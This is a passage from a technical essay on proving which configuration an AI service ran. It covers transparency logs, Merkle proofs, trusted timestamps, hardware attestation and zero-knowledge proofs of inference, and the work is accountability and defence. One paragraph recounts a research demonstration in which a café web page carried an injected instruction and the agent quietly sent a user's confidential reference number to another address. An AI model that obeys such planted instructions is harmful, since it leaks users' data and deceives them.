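The keeper also has to register the policy in the log, apply the latest registered version, and give auditors enough material to repeat its checks. It therefore can't quietly relax the rules for a favoured operator one day and tighten them again the next.

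These steps do not test whether the record is true. If the operator decides in June that "routine" was the wrong label, the procedure in RFC 9943 is to register a new statement under the same issuer and subject, and the old label stays in the log along with the correction.

### Registering only a digest

The operator may not want the log keeper to see the bundle. When a statement is too large or too sensitive to send, RFC 9943 lets the issuer sign a digest of the contents instead. The keeper can then check the signature and register the digest without receiving the bundle. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) gives an example in which the header also specifies the hash function and a web address for the full file. An operator could put the bundle at that address and give only its auditors access.

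In a similar option, called a detached payload, the issuer signs the full bundle but leaves it out of the message. This offers much less secrecy, because the keeper still needs the bundle to verify the signature and the operator has to supply it some other way. An operator that confuses the two options may show the keeper more than it intended.

If the operator registers only a digest, the keeper can't enforce rules about the contents, because it can't see them. For example, it couldn't detect a bundle with no label, or two different bundles both numbered 118. The operator can move the sequence number and the broad label into the signed header, where the keeper can check them. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual draft for recording what AI agents do, takes roughly this approach. Its header carries the sequence number and the link to the previous record, and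 the keeper must reject a record that doesn't fit the chain.

The header and the log's structure also reveal information. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt format and notes that a receipt can reveal how many entries the log held. Its example is a log that contains only notices of security breaches, where each new receipt would disclose the number of earlier breaches. A log reserved for safety-relevant changes would have the same problem, so operators have a reason to put routine and safety-relevant records in one log.

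### Checking that the record is in the log

Suppose that record 118 is the sixth entry in a log that now has eight. Write L1 to L8 for the digests of the entries, N12 for the digest of L1 and L2 together, and so on up the tree:

```
                    root
              /              \
         N1234                N5678
        /     \              /     \
     N12       N34        N56       N78
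    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4    L5   L6   L7   L8
```

An inclusion proof for record 118 consists of its position, the size of the log and three digests: L5, N78 and N1234. The checker, who has the record, computes

L6 = H(0 ‖ record 118)

N56 = H(1 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)

N5678 = H(1 ‖ N56 ‖ N78)

root = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N5678).

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that distinguish entries from internal nodes, so nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry. Finally, the checker verifies the log keeper's signature on the root.

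If someone had changed "safety-relevant" to "routine" in the checker's copy, L6 and every digest above it would change, and the signature check would fail. An attacker would need a collision in the hash function to make an altered record produce the signed root. The receipts that Steele and colleagues recommend leave out the root, so the checker has to compute it. Otherwise, software might verify the signature on a supplied root without checking that root against the record.

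The proof contains one 32-byte hash for each level of the tree, so the proof for a log with a million entries has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds only 32 bytes. The checker can do all this offline, years later, with the keeper's public key.

An inclusion proof covers the log at one moment. It doesn't show that the keeper has left the earlier entries alone since then, which takes a *consistency proof* between two states of the log. Suppose that an auditor noted the root on 3 March, when the log had six entries. To connect that root with the current one, the keeper sends N1234, N56 and N78, and the auditor computes

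old root = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N56)

new root = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ H(1 ‖ N56 ‖ N78)).

The old root must match the one in the auditor's note, and the new root must match the one the keeper now signs. Both calculations use the same N1234 and N56, so if both roots match, the first six entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. These proofs also stay short. In an example by Steele and colleagues, six hashes connect a log of 20 entries with the same log after it has grown to 104.

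RFC 9943 requires receipts to support inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. A rule for AI operators should require both. Without consistency proofs, an auditor would have to download the whole log and rehash it to check whether the keeper had rewritten it.

Emirdag uses a simple chain of hashes instead of a tree and claims that it gives the same structural guarantee. The chain does fix each record's position, but to show that record 118 still belongs to a chain of 5,000 records, the keeper must supply data from every record in between. This hardly matters for an operator that makes a few hundred changes a year, but it would be a nuisance in a log shared by a whole industry.

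### When a log shows different histories to different people

All these proofs can succeed even if the keeper shows the auditor and the regulator different versions of the log. A keeper acting alone can't alter record 118, because it lacks the operator's key, but it can leave the record out of the regulator's version. If the operator helps by signing two versions of record 118, the auditor might see one labelled "safety-relevant" while the regulator sees one labelled "routine".

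The auditor and the regulator can expose the deception by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the keeper, are evidence of fraud that anyone can verify. If the two versions have different lengths, the keeper can't produce a consistency proof between them. But the victims have to know about each other and compare their roots, and an ordinary user probably won't.

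Independent witnesses can compare roots for everyone. A witness is an organisation that remembers the last root it accepted from a log. When the keeper presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old root, checks it, and signs the new root. It never reads the records and has to store only a root and an entry count for each log. Some witnesses may also keep a full copy of the log, which is useful if the keeper loses its data or closes down.

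Users, auditors and regulators can then ignore any root that too few witnesses have signed. If there are *n* witnesses and a root needs *k* signatures, a keeper with two histories needs *k* signatures on each. Any two groups of *k* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members. An honest witness won't sign both histories, so the keeper has to corrupt at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses.

One corrupt witness could be enough if three of the five signatures are required, but the keeper would need three corrupt witnesses if four are required. Requiring four also means that two broken witness servers would prevent the log from getting any new root accepted.

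RFC 9943 requires that everyone with access to a log see the same history, but it leaves the method to whoever builds the log, mentioning trusted hardware, consensus protocols and cryptographic evidence as possibilities. Emirdag describes the requirement as a guarantee that two people can't receive different versions. That is too strong, because a receipt from a dishonest log keeper looks the same as one from an honest keeper. When an AI operator claims to use a "SCITT log", a reader still needs to know who witnesses it.

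### Who could run the log

RFC 9943 doesn't require a single central log, and several kinds of organisation could keep one for AI operators.

| Log keeper | Attraction | What outsiders have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The operator itself | Needs no new institution | Independent witnesses are watching the log |
| A company that the operator pays | Can build up expertise and sign service contracts | It would rather lose a customer than help one cheat |
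| A group of AI companies | Rivals have reasons to catch one another | They won't protect one another when bad news would hurt them all |
| A regulator or other public body | May have the power to make registration compulsory | It keeps sensitive submissions confidential, and other countries trust it |

Emirdag argues that the operator should not keep the log, because protection against tampering is void if the same organisation also issues the records. That is right when outsiders have only receipts to check. The argument is less convincing when independent witnesses sign the log's roots, because the operator then can't rewrite anything below a root that they have signed. The operator could still refuse a record that an auditor wanted to register, or shut the log down.

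Emirdag's draft requires a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the AI agent's behaviour, but an operator and a custodian could still work together to fabricate, suppress or change evidence. The draft calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". Involving more parties makes collusion harder. An operator can register the same record in several logs and attach all the receipts, so that someone who distrusts a commercial log can rely on a public body's log instead. Requiring two logs under different control, plus witnesses from outside the AI industry, would burden the operator with little more than some extra network traffic.

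The keeper's old public keys, like the operator's, have to stay available for years. In the draft on programming interfaces, Birkholz and colleagues recommend that log keepers publish retired keys for as long as anyone may need to verify a receipt. Someone with an old receipt can also ask the keeper for a new one for the same record in the same position, signed with the keeper's current key.

If someone steals a log's key, RFC 9943 allows the log's keeper to roll the log back to a point before the theft and start again with new keys. If the theft happened on 1 March, the rollback would remove record 118 and everything else registered since then. The operator would have to register record 118 again, with a later date, and would need separate evidence that it already existed on 3 March.

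### What a timestamp proves, and what it doesn't

A trusted timestamp can provide that separate evidence by showing that the bundle existed no later than the stated time *T*. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out the standard protocol, RFC 3161, for getting a timestamp from an outside authority. It also lets an organisation run its own authority for internal use. An operator that did so would again be relying on its own clock, so a rule has to name the authorities whose timestamps it accepts.

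The keeper of a log records when it added each entry, but the receipt format by Steele and colleagues doesn't require receipts to include that time. Since the keeper can issue new receipts for old records, a date on a receipt may be only the date of reissue. To prove that a record existed by 14:05, the operator needs either a receipt that includes the registration time or a timestamp from someone else. If witnesses add the time whenever they sign a root, checkers can compare times from several clocks.

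A timestamp without a log entry doesn't show whether the operator also timestamped other versions of the same record. For example, at 14:05 on 3 March, the operator could obtain timestamps for two versions of record 118, one labelled "routine" and the other "safety-relevant". After watching how the looser filter behaved for two days, it could register the version that suited it and destroy the other. The surviving timestamp would be genuine, and because a timestamp authority doesn't publish a list of what it has stamped, nobody else would know that the operator had chosen between two versions. If the operator registered both versions in a public log, everyone could see both entries.

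Upper bounds also leave open how *old* a record is. The operator might have signed the 3 March bundle in January. To rule this out, it can include a fresh, unpredictable public value in the bytes that it signs, much as someone might hold up that day's newspaper in a photograph. A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, would do. If the beacon published the value at time *B*, the operator can't have signed the bundle before *B*. Together with the timestamp, this gives

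*B* ≤ time of signing ≤ *T*.

With *B* at 14:00 and *T* at 14:05, outsiders know that the operator finished the record between those times. This is most useful for approvals, because a reviewer whose signature covers the 14:00 value can't have signed a batch of forms the week before. The lower bound applies only to the signed record as a whole. The prompt behind the commitment may be months old, and the engineer may have chosen the label in February and added the random value at the last minute. Beacons also keep their past values public, so an operator can pick an old one, and the bound is useful only when the value is recent.

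The inequality doesn't include the time the change took effect, 14:02 in the example. No combination of signatures, receipts and timestamps on the record can establish that time, because none of them depends on what the servers were doing.

In the 3 March example, the claimed time of effect is 14:02 on 3 March, regardless of when the operator registers the record. If the operator registers it at 14:05 that day, it has committed itself to the label "safety-relevant" before a complaint arrives that evening. If it registers the same record at 14:05 on 5 March, outsiders know only that the record existed by then, and the operator has had two days to watch the results and read the news before choosing its words.

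A random value from 14:00 on 3 March would only narrow the late record's signing time to a period of 48 hours and five minutes, most of it after the operator could have learned how the change was going. A separate timestamp from 3 March would help more, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the discarded version.

### What "logged at the time" can mean in a rule

If a law or contract required operators to log changes "at the time", people could argue about what that means. One workable rule would require the operator to register the record, or its digest, in an approved log within 15 minutes of the first user request that the new configuration handles. The record of 14:05 on 3 March would meet that deadline with 12 minutes to spare, while the one from 5 March would be more than 47 hours late.

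Counting from the first request matters because operators often introduce changes gradually. Otherwise, if 1% of users got the new prompt at 14:02 on 3 March and everyone else got it on 5 March, an operator could claim that the change happened on 5 March. The rule should also use the log's registration time rather than a date inside the record. Birkholz and colleagues warn that readers can't even assume that log entries appear in the order operators signed them, unless the log's policy guarantees it.

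The 15-minute deadline still runs from a time the operator reports. An operator that missed it could falsely record that the change took effect at 14:02 on 5 March and appear to comply. The log wouldn't show that the time was false, but it would preserve the operator's signed claim, which a user with saved answers from 4 March might later contradict.

A stricter rule would require the receipt before the first request. The deployment software could then block any configuration without one, and the operator would have to label the change before any user had tried it. Logs can take many seconds or longer to register a record, and this delay is more tolerable for a planned prompt edit than for an emergency filter repair. Registering only a digest first would avoid delays over the wording of public fields. If the operator cancelled a change at the last moment, the log would already contain a record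 of it, and the operator would have to register a second record to report the cancellation.

Emirdag's draft distinguishes when an action finished, when the operator's software captured it, and when the log keeper admitted the record. The capture must come no earlier than the action and within 300 seconds of submission, but the draft sets no limit on the time between action and capture. An operator could therefore make the change to the assistant at 14:02 on 3 March, capture it at 14:03 on 5 March and submit it at 14:05. The record would meet the draft's time limits despite being two days late.

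The same draft tells the keeper to reject any record that breaks its policy. Rejecting late change records would be a mistake, because it would give operators that missed the deadline a technical excuse for leaving no public record. The keeper should accept late records, show their true registration times, and leave any penalty to the regulator.

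## Evidence from the hardware that runs the model

The log receipt and timestamp for record 118 would look the same even if the new prompt had never reached a server. Everything in the record comes from the operator, so the record can't be more accurate than the operator's knowledge. This is the main argument for also requiring a hardware report, and it holds even if operators are honest.

An operator may not know about a routing fault like Anthropic's or an unapproved edit like the one to Grok's prompt. A machine that measures the software it loads would still produce different evidence in both cases, as long as it measured the part that differed. This evidence can also help show when a change took effect, which signatures and timestamps on a record can't do.

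### Who does what in remote attestation

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a machine gives someone elsewhere evidence of the software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe an architecture for it that doesn't depend on any particular chip or data format. It assigns the work to several roles:

| Role | In the 3 March case | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server that runs the assistant | Produces evidence, including signed measurements |
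| Endorser | The chip manufacturer | Vouches that the chip measures and signs correctly |
| Reference value provider | The operator, or an auditor who has inspected the software | Supplies the measurements that count as acceptable |
| Verifier | An independent checking service | Compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result |
| Relying party | A user, an auditor or a regulator | Decides what to do with the result |

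Users don't have to interpret a chip's report themselves, because a verifier can do it for them. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier and shows the result to everyone. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. An assistant with millions of users would probably use the passport model, because one check can serve all of them. But a result from the morning of 3 March doesn't show what the server was running that afternoon, so a regulator looking into the change would do better to request fresh evidence and choose the verifier.

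RFC 9334 allows one organisation to fill several roles. If the operator fills most of them, outsiders are back to taking its word.

### From start-up to a signed answer

Measurement begins before the operating system loads. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give in RFC 9334, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader and then runs it. The bootloader does the same with the core of the operating system, which can go on to hash the application. Each layer has to measure the next one before starting it, because a malicious program that was already running could hide its own presence. The chip typically keeps the result in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite:

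new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next component).

A malicious program can add more digests after its own, but it would have to break the hash function to return the register to the value that the approved software would have produced.

The chip then signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications, and writes the hardware report as

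A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp),

where M is the measurement. The nonce is a random number that the checker sends when it asks for a report. Without one, the operator could save a genuine report on 2 March and present it again on 4 March. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft format for signed receipts from enclaves, requires at least 64 bits of randomness. The nonce also has to come from the party doing the checking, since a machine that chose its own challenge could prepare the answer in advance.

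When the report arrives, the verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares M with its reference values. Even if M matches, Tsyrulnikov says the verifier should reject machines that are in debug mode, which can weaken the enclave's isolation, or whose security updates are out of date.

The operator could still cheat by keeping an enclave running the declared software to answer challenges while an ordinary server answers users. To prevent this, the software inside the enclave generates a key pair and puts the public key into the hardware report. Intel's TDX, an enclave technology for whole virtual machines, leaves 64 bytes in each report for the software to fill. Tsyrulnikov's construction fills them with a SHA-512 digest of data that includes the public key and the nonce. If the private key never leaves the enclave, any answer signed with it came from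 software with the reported measurement.

The receipt contains digests of the request and the answer, so a user can show it to a regulator months later. An encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave gives the user similar assurance during the conversation, but leaves no evidence that would convince a third party.

The hardware report usually dates from start-up, so a receipt for an answer given at 15:00 relies on the measured software having behaved properly between start-up and 15:00. The two digests also don't prove that the model produced this answer to this request. Someone has to read the code that signs the receipts to establish that.

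### What a measurement covers

A measurement normally describes what the machine loaded at start-up. If the server fetches its system prompt from a database after that, the operator can replace the prompt without altering the measurement. Users would see valid hardware reports from before and after the change, and might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

The operator can avoid this by storing the prompt in the measured software image, or by putting only the prompt's digest in the measured settings and having the measured software check the prompt against that digest before using it. The software can also add the prompt's digest to a register while the machine is running. TDX has four such registers, and applications can extend one of them with digests of whatever they load.

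Checkers need to request the registers that identify the application, because Tsyrulnikov's format makes them optional on Intel's hardware and the software that issues the receipt determines which to include. A checker that accepts only the mandatory registers can confirm that the platform started properly, but not which application it then ran.

The format has a field for the model's digest, which the application itself fills in. Tsyrulnikov warns that this digest alone doesn't prove that the machine loaded that model. The format has no field for a system prompt or a filter, so the 3 March change would appear only in the measurements, and only if the operator had arranged for them to cover it.

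For the eight components of the configuration, coverage would look roughly like this:

| Component | How a measurement can cover it | What can still change unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Measured software checks the digest of every file | Nothing, if the check is complete |
| System prompt | The same kind of check, or a copy in the measured image | Text that an outside server adds to requests |
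| Safety filters | They run in the same enclave, or in another one that the first checks | Any filter on an ordinary server |
| Retrieval sources | The search rules are in the measured settings | The pages themselves |
| Tools | The image contains the list of tools and the code that calls them | The outside services behind the tools |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The defaults are in the measured settings | Values that arrive with each request |
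| Routing | The router runs in an enclave | An ordinary router's choice among approved servers |
| Serving software and hardware | The measured image and the chip's own report | Flaws that nobody has found yet |

Graphics processors (GPUs) complicate this further because they perform most of a language model's computation and have their own attestation. RFC 9334 treats such systems as composite devices, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on. Tsyrulnikov's receipts cover only the main processor, and the draft forbids presenting them as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode.

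### A loader that checks the model first

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a working system called CORDE that solves the loading problem for the model itself. It runs Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA H100 GPU inside an enclave. The weights are too large to store conveniently in the measured software image, so the image contains the expected digests and the server downloads the weights separately. At start-up, a loader compares the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and the model's configuration files with those digests. The inference server can't load the model until all of these match.

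Before the inference server starts, a separate check confirms that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode. This check is part of the measured software, so users who trust the measurement don't have to examine the GPU's evidence themselves. The measurement also covers the other software images and their start-up commands. An operator could presumably protect a system prompt the same way by storing it, or its digest, in one of those images.

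CORDE's log records disclosures of user data, not configuration changes. Before an AI agent sends anything derived from a user's conversation to an outside service, the system must log the exact contents, the recipient and a reason. The log runs in a second enclave, where it generates its own key pair, and the public key identifies it. Each inference server accepts one log key at start-up and can't switch to another. Users see that key when they verify the server, and later check that the same log signed their records.

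Without this link, an operator could run two logs with identical, properly attested software, send the records to one and show users the other. Both logs would pass every hardware check. Public logs deal with conflicting histories by having outside witnesses compare roots, whereas CORDE relies on the chip to protect the log's current state. A reader sends a fresh nonce, and the log signs it together with the number of the reader's latest record, so the reader can immediately detect a gap or an old copy. But if too many of the log's servers crash together, the signing key can be lost, and users can no longer retrieve and verify their records.

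The same order of events would suit configuration changes. If the software that waits for the log's receipt ran in an enclave, the operator's staff couldn't skip the wait without changing the enclave's measurement.

Shiina and colleagues measured how much the logging slows an agent by running 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. Each task involved about 18.5 log entries, which took 43 milliseconds each. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, but its tool calls and final answers were identical with and without the log, so the timings are still comparable. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log. When the researchers deliberately made the log fail, the corresponding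 requests didn't go out. They say that such tests fall short of a formal security proof.

In a separate test, the log handled about 880 entries a second, so an operator making a few hundred configuration changes a year would put almost no load on it.

Another of their demonstrations shows that attestation does not ensure good behaviour. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number, told it not to pass the number on, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent did so without telling the user. The leak happened even though the system was running exactly the software that its measurements described. The log let the user discover the leak afterwards.

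### A secret rubric for grant applications

Bicakci's design covers more of what changed on 3 March, but nobody has built it yet. A funding agency that uses a model to help score applications has a secrecy problem much like the operator's. Applicants who knew the scoring rubric could tailor their applications to the model, but a rejected applicant deserves some proof that the agency applied the declared rubric to the right document.

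The enclave measures the serving software, the weights, the rubric and the prompt template. When it scores an application, it signs a bundle that contains digests of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model and the output. The bundle also contains the measurement, the hardware report, an outside timestamp and the output itself. An appeal board can check, without seeing the rubric, that the agency scored the submitted file under the approved rubric and that nobody altered the scores afterwards.

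The approved digests come from a manifest that the agency signs and publishes in a transparency log when it adopts the policy. This prevents the agency from quietly redefining "approved" after a complaint. For a hosted assistant, the approved digests could come from the operator's change records, with each record supplying the next reference value.

An operator would need to address two details before copying Bicakci's design. The design cleans each document outside the enclave, so if the cleaning software dropped a paragraph, the enclave would score only the remaining text. An auditor would have to repeat the cleaning and compare digests to detect the omission. The published manifest also consists of hashes, and the design doesn't call for salts, so someone could guess edits to the rubric and check the guesses against the hashes.

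Neither CORDE nor Bicakci's system has a record for the configuration change itself. CORDE has code, measurements and tests, but it protects a log of something else. Bicakci's system ties the model, rubric, prompt and output together, which is closer to what a user of the assistant needs, but it has no prototype to show that it works at scale.

### The 3 March change as two measurements

An operator could combine these ideas with the commitments in its signed bundles. Suppose that the serving software and the loader are public, and that the measured settings contain the eight new commitments from record 118. In simplified form,

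M118 = H(digest of the software ‖ C1 ‖ C2 ‖ … ‖ C8).

When the server starts, the operator sends the loader the new prompt and its salt over an encrypted connection. The loader computes H(salt ‖ prompt), compares the result with the commitment in the settings, and stops if they differ. It does the same for the filter and every other component it can check this way.

Anyone who has record 118 and the public software can calculate M118 without seeing the prompt. The 3 March change replaces M117 with M118 as the accepted measurement. Verifiers accept both during the rollout. Once the operator declares the rollout complete, they stop accepting M117, and a server that still runs the old settings fails the check. The settings contain salted commitments instead of the prompt because a measurement that covered the prompt directly would act as an unsalted digest.

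Suppose a verifier sends a challenge at 14:00 and gets back M117, then sends another at 14:05 and gets back M118. At least one server had the old configuration at 14:00 and at least one had the new configuration by 14:05, which is consistent with the claimed time of 14:02. If a user has a receipt from 16:00 with a nonce the user chose that afternoon, and the receipt leads back to M117, some users were still getting the old prompt two hours later. The verifier should take these times from its own clock. In the March revision of the receipt draft, Tsyrulnikov notes that an enclave on Amazon's Nitro system gets the time from its host, so an operator that controls the host can influence the time in a hardware-backed receipt.

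If the digest of the weights hasn't changed, the verifier also learns that the weights are the same as before. It learns that the server loaded a prompt and a filter that match the new commitments, but not what they contain. An enclave's signature doesn't make the label "safety-relevant" any more trustworthy. A draft of the general standard for attestation tokens included a field in which a device stated its own security level. The published version omits the field because, as Tsyrulnikov explains, such a statement proves nothing.

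Restarting an enclave for every prompt edit could be slow, since the machine has to load the weights again. The loader could instead add each new commitment to a register while the server keeps running. With C117 and C118 standing for the full sets of commitments in the two records, the register would contain

H(H(0 ‖ C117) ‖ C118).

A verifier can recompute the register's expected value from the public records. If the operator had briefly loaded an unrecorded prompt between two recorded configurations, the register would hold a different value, and the operator couldn't correct it without a restart. This check works only if all configuration changes go through the measured loader.

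### Who has to be trusted, and what it costs

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the chip manufacturer. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges in the March revision that a hardware flaw breaks every guarantee in the receipts, and that the format has no procedure for revoking compromised machines. Bicakci adds that a state with detailed knowledge of a chip might be able to forge the chip's reports.

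Even so, the manufacturer is usually a separate company that also serves other customers, and a false report would normally require its cooperation or a serious flaw in its product. For high-stakes decisions, Bicakci suggests using chips from several makers. The operator can also record its hardware reports in a public log on the day they are produced, so that they remain credible if someone later extracts a chip's signing key. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but they require far more computation for large language models.

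A harder problem is interpreting M118, which is only a string of bits. If the operator supplies both the measurement and the reference value, a match shows only that the machine runs what the operator approved, which might include a hidden way to swap the prompt. Shiina and colleagues leave it to providers to publish their code or have a trusted third party review it. Publishing the code works well when the secret parts are data and the surrounding software is not especially valuable. The operator can then publish the loader and keep the prompt behind its commitment, so outsiders can work out what every part of M118 means except the contents of the commitments.

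An auditor who reviews private code must be able to reproduce the measurement from it, because otherwise the operator could show the auditor one version and run another. Bicakci would also move custody of the reference values from the agency to a regulator or a group of independent organisations. Without public code or an independent reviewer, a hardware report shows little more than a match with the operator's own list.

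The scheme is weakest when one company fills every role. Amazon, for example, designs the Nitro system, vouches for it and runs it in its own data centres. If it served one of its own models this way and also ran the verifier, it would be endorsing evidence about itself. A company can avoid this by using another company's chips and an independent verifier. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes an enclave for testing AI systems under regulatory supervision, in which several regulators can check the same evidence without trusting one another or the company. The enclave was built with Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100, so a company that served its own model on such a machine would at least not be vouching for its own chips.

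Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to attack its protections. Duddu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model, although operators or their cloud providers normally have that access.

Signing adds almost no time. Tsyrulnikov estimates that the hashes and signature take about 37 microseconds per answer on one Amazon server and 62 on a slower Google one. Duddu and colleagues report an overhead of less than 1% for attestation in their tests with AI agents. But these figures don't measure how much slower the model runs inside an enclave than on an ordinary server, which an operator would want to know first. CORDE's 0.44% doesn't measure this either, because the system without the log was already running in an enclave. Bicakci expects this overhead to vary with input length and memory demands, and advises agencies to measure it on their own systems. CORDE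 also ran a fairly small model on a single GPU. The largest hosted models need many GPUs, and an operator would have to attest all of them.

Ristea and Mavroudis consider deployment cost the main limitation of this kind of attestation, citing the hardware, the engineering work and a key management system that AI services don't yet have. Companies seem willing to pay for some of this anyway, because enclaves also protect customers' data. Microsoft announced confidential inference on Azure in 2024, and Shiina and colleagues mention similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's service has a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. An operator that had already bought the hardware for privacy could add change records at much lower cost, but outsiders can't make it do so, and they get no hardware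 evidence without its cooperation.

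## Zero-knowledge proofs about the model and the change

With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders don't have to trust the chip maker. The operator publishes a commitment to its model and attaches a proof to a reply. Anyone with an ordinary computer can then check that the committed model produced that reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs of this kind and objects that a signed receipt is only "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

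The third view is appealing because the check is designed to work against an operator that is trying to cheat, and a regulator can repeat it years later without the weights or anyone's permission. The regulator must still trust the underlying mathematics, the checking software, and whoever vouches that the published commitment belongs to the right model.

### The parts of a proof

A proof concerns a *public statement*, x, and a *secret witness*, w. The *prover* knows both, while the *verifier* sees only x and the proof. They agree beforehand on a test R that takes x and w and returns yes or no. The prover claims to know a w for which R(x, w) = yes. For a reply from a hosted model, x contains the request, the reply and the commitment to the model, and w contains the weights and every intermediate number the model computed.

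A proof system should have three properties. *Completeness* means an honest prover with a valid witness can convince the verifier. Song's target is at most one failure in about a million replies. *Soundness* means a prover without a valid witness has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier. *Zero knowledge* means a program that knows only x could produce files indistinguishable from real proofs, so real proofs can't contain usable information about w.

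The verifier doesn't rerun the model. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices, and there is an old shortcut for checking such products. Suppose that someone claims AB = C for three matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, using whole numbers modulo a large prime p. Computing AB in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

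A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, at least one row of AB − C is not all zeros. Call that row d. The test can pass only if d · r = 0, which happens for one choice of r in p. With a 64-bit prime, a wrong answer therefore gets through about once in 2^64 attempts.

Modern proof systems extend this idea to checkers who don't have the matrices. The prover commits to the weights and intermediate results, receives random challenges, and answers with a few combinations of the committed numbers, masked so that they don't reveal the weights. The prover must commit before seeing the challenge, because if it knew r in advance, it could construct a wrong C that passes. To avoid a live exchange, the software derives the challenges from a hash of everything the prover has committed to so far.

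### FlashProve and what it costs

In early November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that applies this method to a model with about 400 billion parameters. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on a version of Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion parameters. FlashProve works only with models of this type.

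The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and customers download a 6.5 MB commitment. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest that FlashProve can handle, is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. These are Anthropic's own measurements. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, gives almost the same proof size and speed.

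Each commitment lasts for about 16 million requests, because the randomness that hides the weights is used up. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, which is about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

On one H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second, so a full request takes a little over nine seconds. In Anthropic's comparisons, this is roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used serving program, needs for the same text. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with prompt processing, in which the server reads a request all at once. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the multiple for complete conversations would probably be lower.

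Proving replies at scale would still be expensive. To prove a million full-length requests a day, an operator would need about 108 H100s running around the clock and would produce nearly 19 terabytes of proofs. The operator would more plausibly prove a small sample, chosen by an auditor after the replies had gone out. An enclave adds far less to the cost of each reply, but it requires trusting the chip maker.

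Proofs of this size were infeasible until recently. Solberg reports that zkLLM, from 2024, could prove a single inference by models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports a time of about 22 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *TopLoc* (2025) estimates that an earlier system would take about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to check it. Anthropic compares its system with VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Maverick model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

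By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice to follow the 1,024-token window. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply with no measurable loss of speed. However, it also accepts tokens that were not the top choice, within limits that someone has to set. Neither policy checks random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers. If the operator cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

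### Why none of the 192 ordinary replies matched

The researchers also compared 192 replies from a conventional server with the choices of FlashProve's version of the model. None matched that version's top choice at every position. Ticong, who reports the result, adds that the researchers scored these replies without running the full cryptographic check, and that the mismatch doesn't suggest that anyone substituted a different model.

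The cause is floating-point arithmetic, which ordinary servers use. It keeps only a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each step. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. On a GPU, the order of additions can depend on the software and on how many other requests the server is handling. The same weights and prompt can therefore give slightly different scores, and when two words are nearly tied, a different word can score highest, which changes the text that every later word is based on.

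A proof needs a calculation with one right answer. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with an integer version that specifies every rounding step. According to Solberg, its top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a reply had the lower rate at each position independently, the chance that 100 tokens in a row would match is

0.932^100 ≈ 0.0009,

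or less than one in a thousand. The real rate may be lower for text that the model wrote itself, since it tends to be more certain there, but even small differences add up over a long reply.

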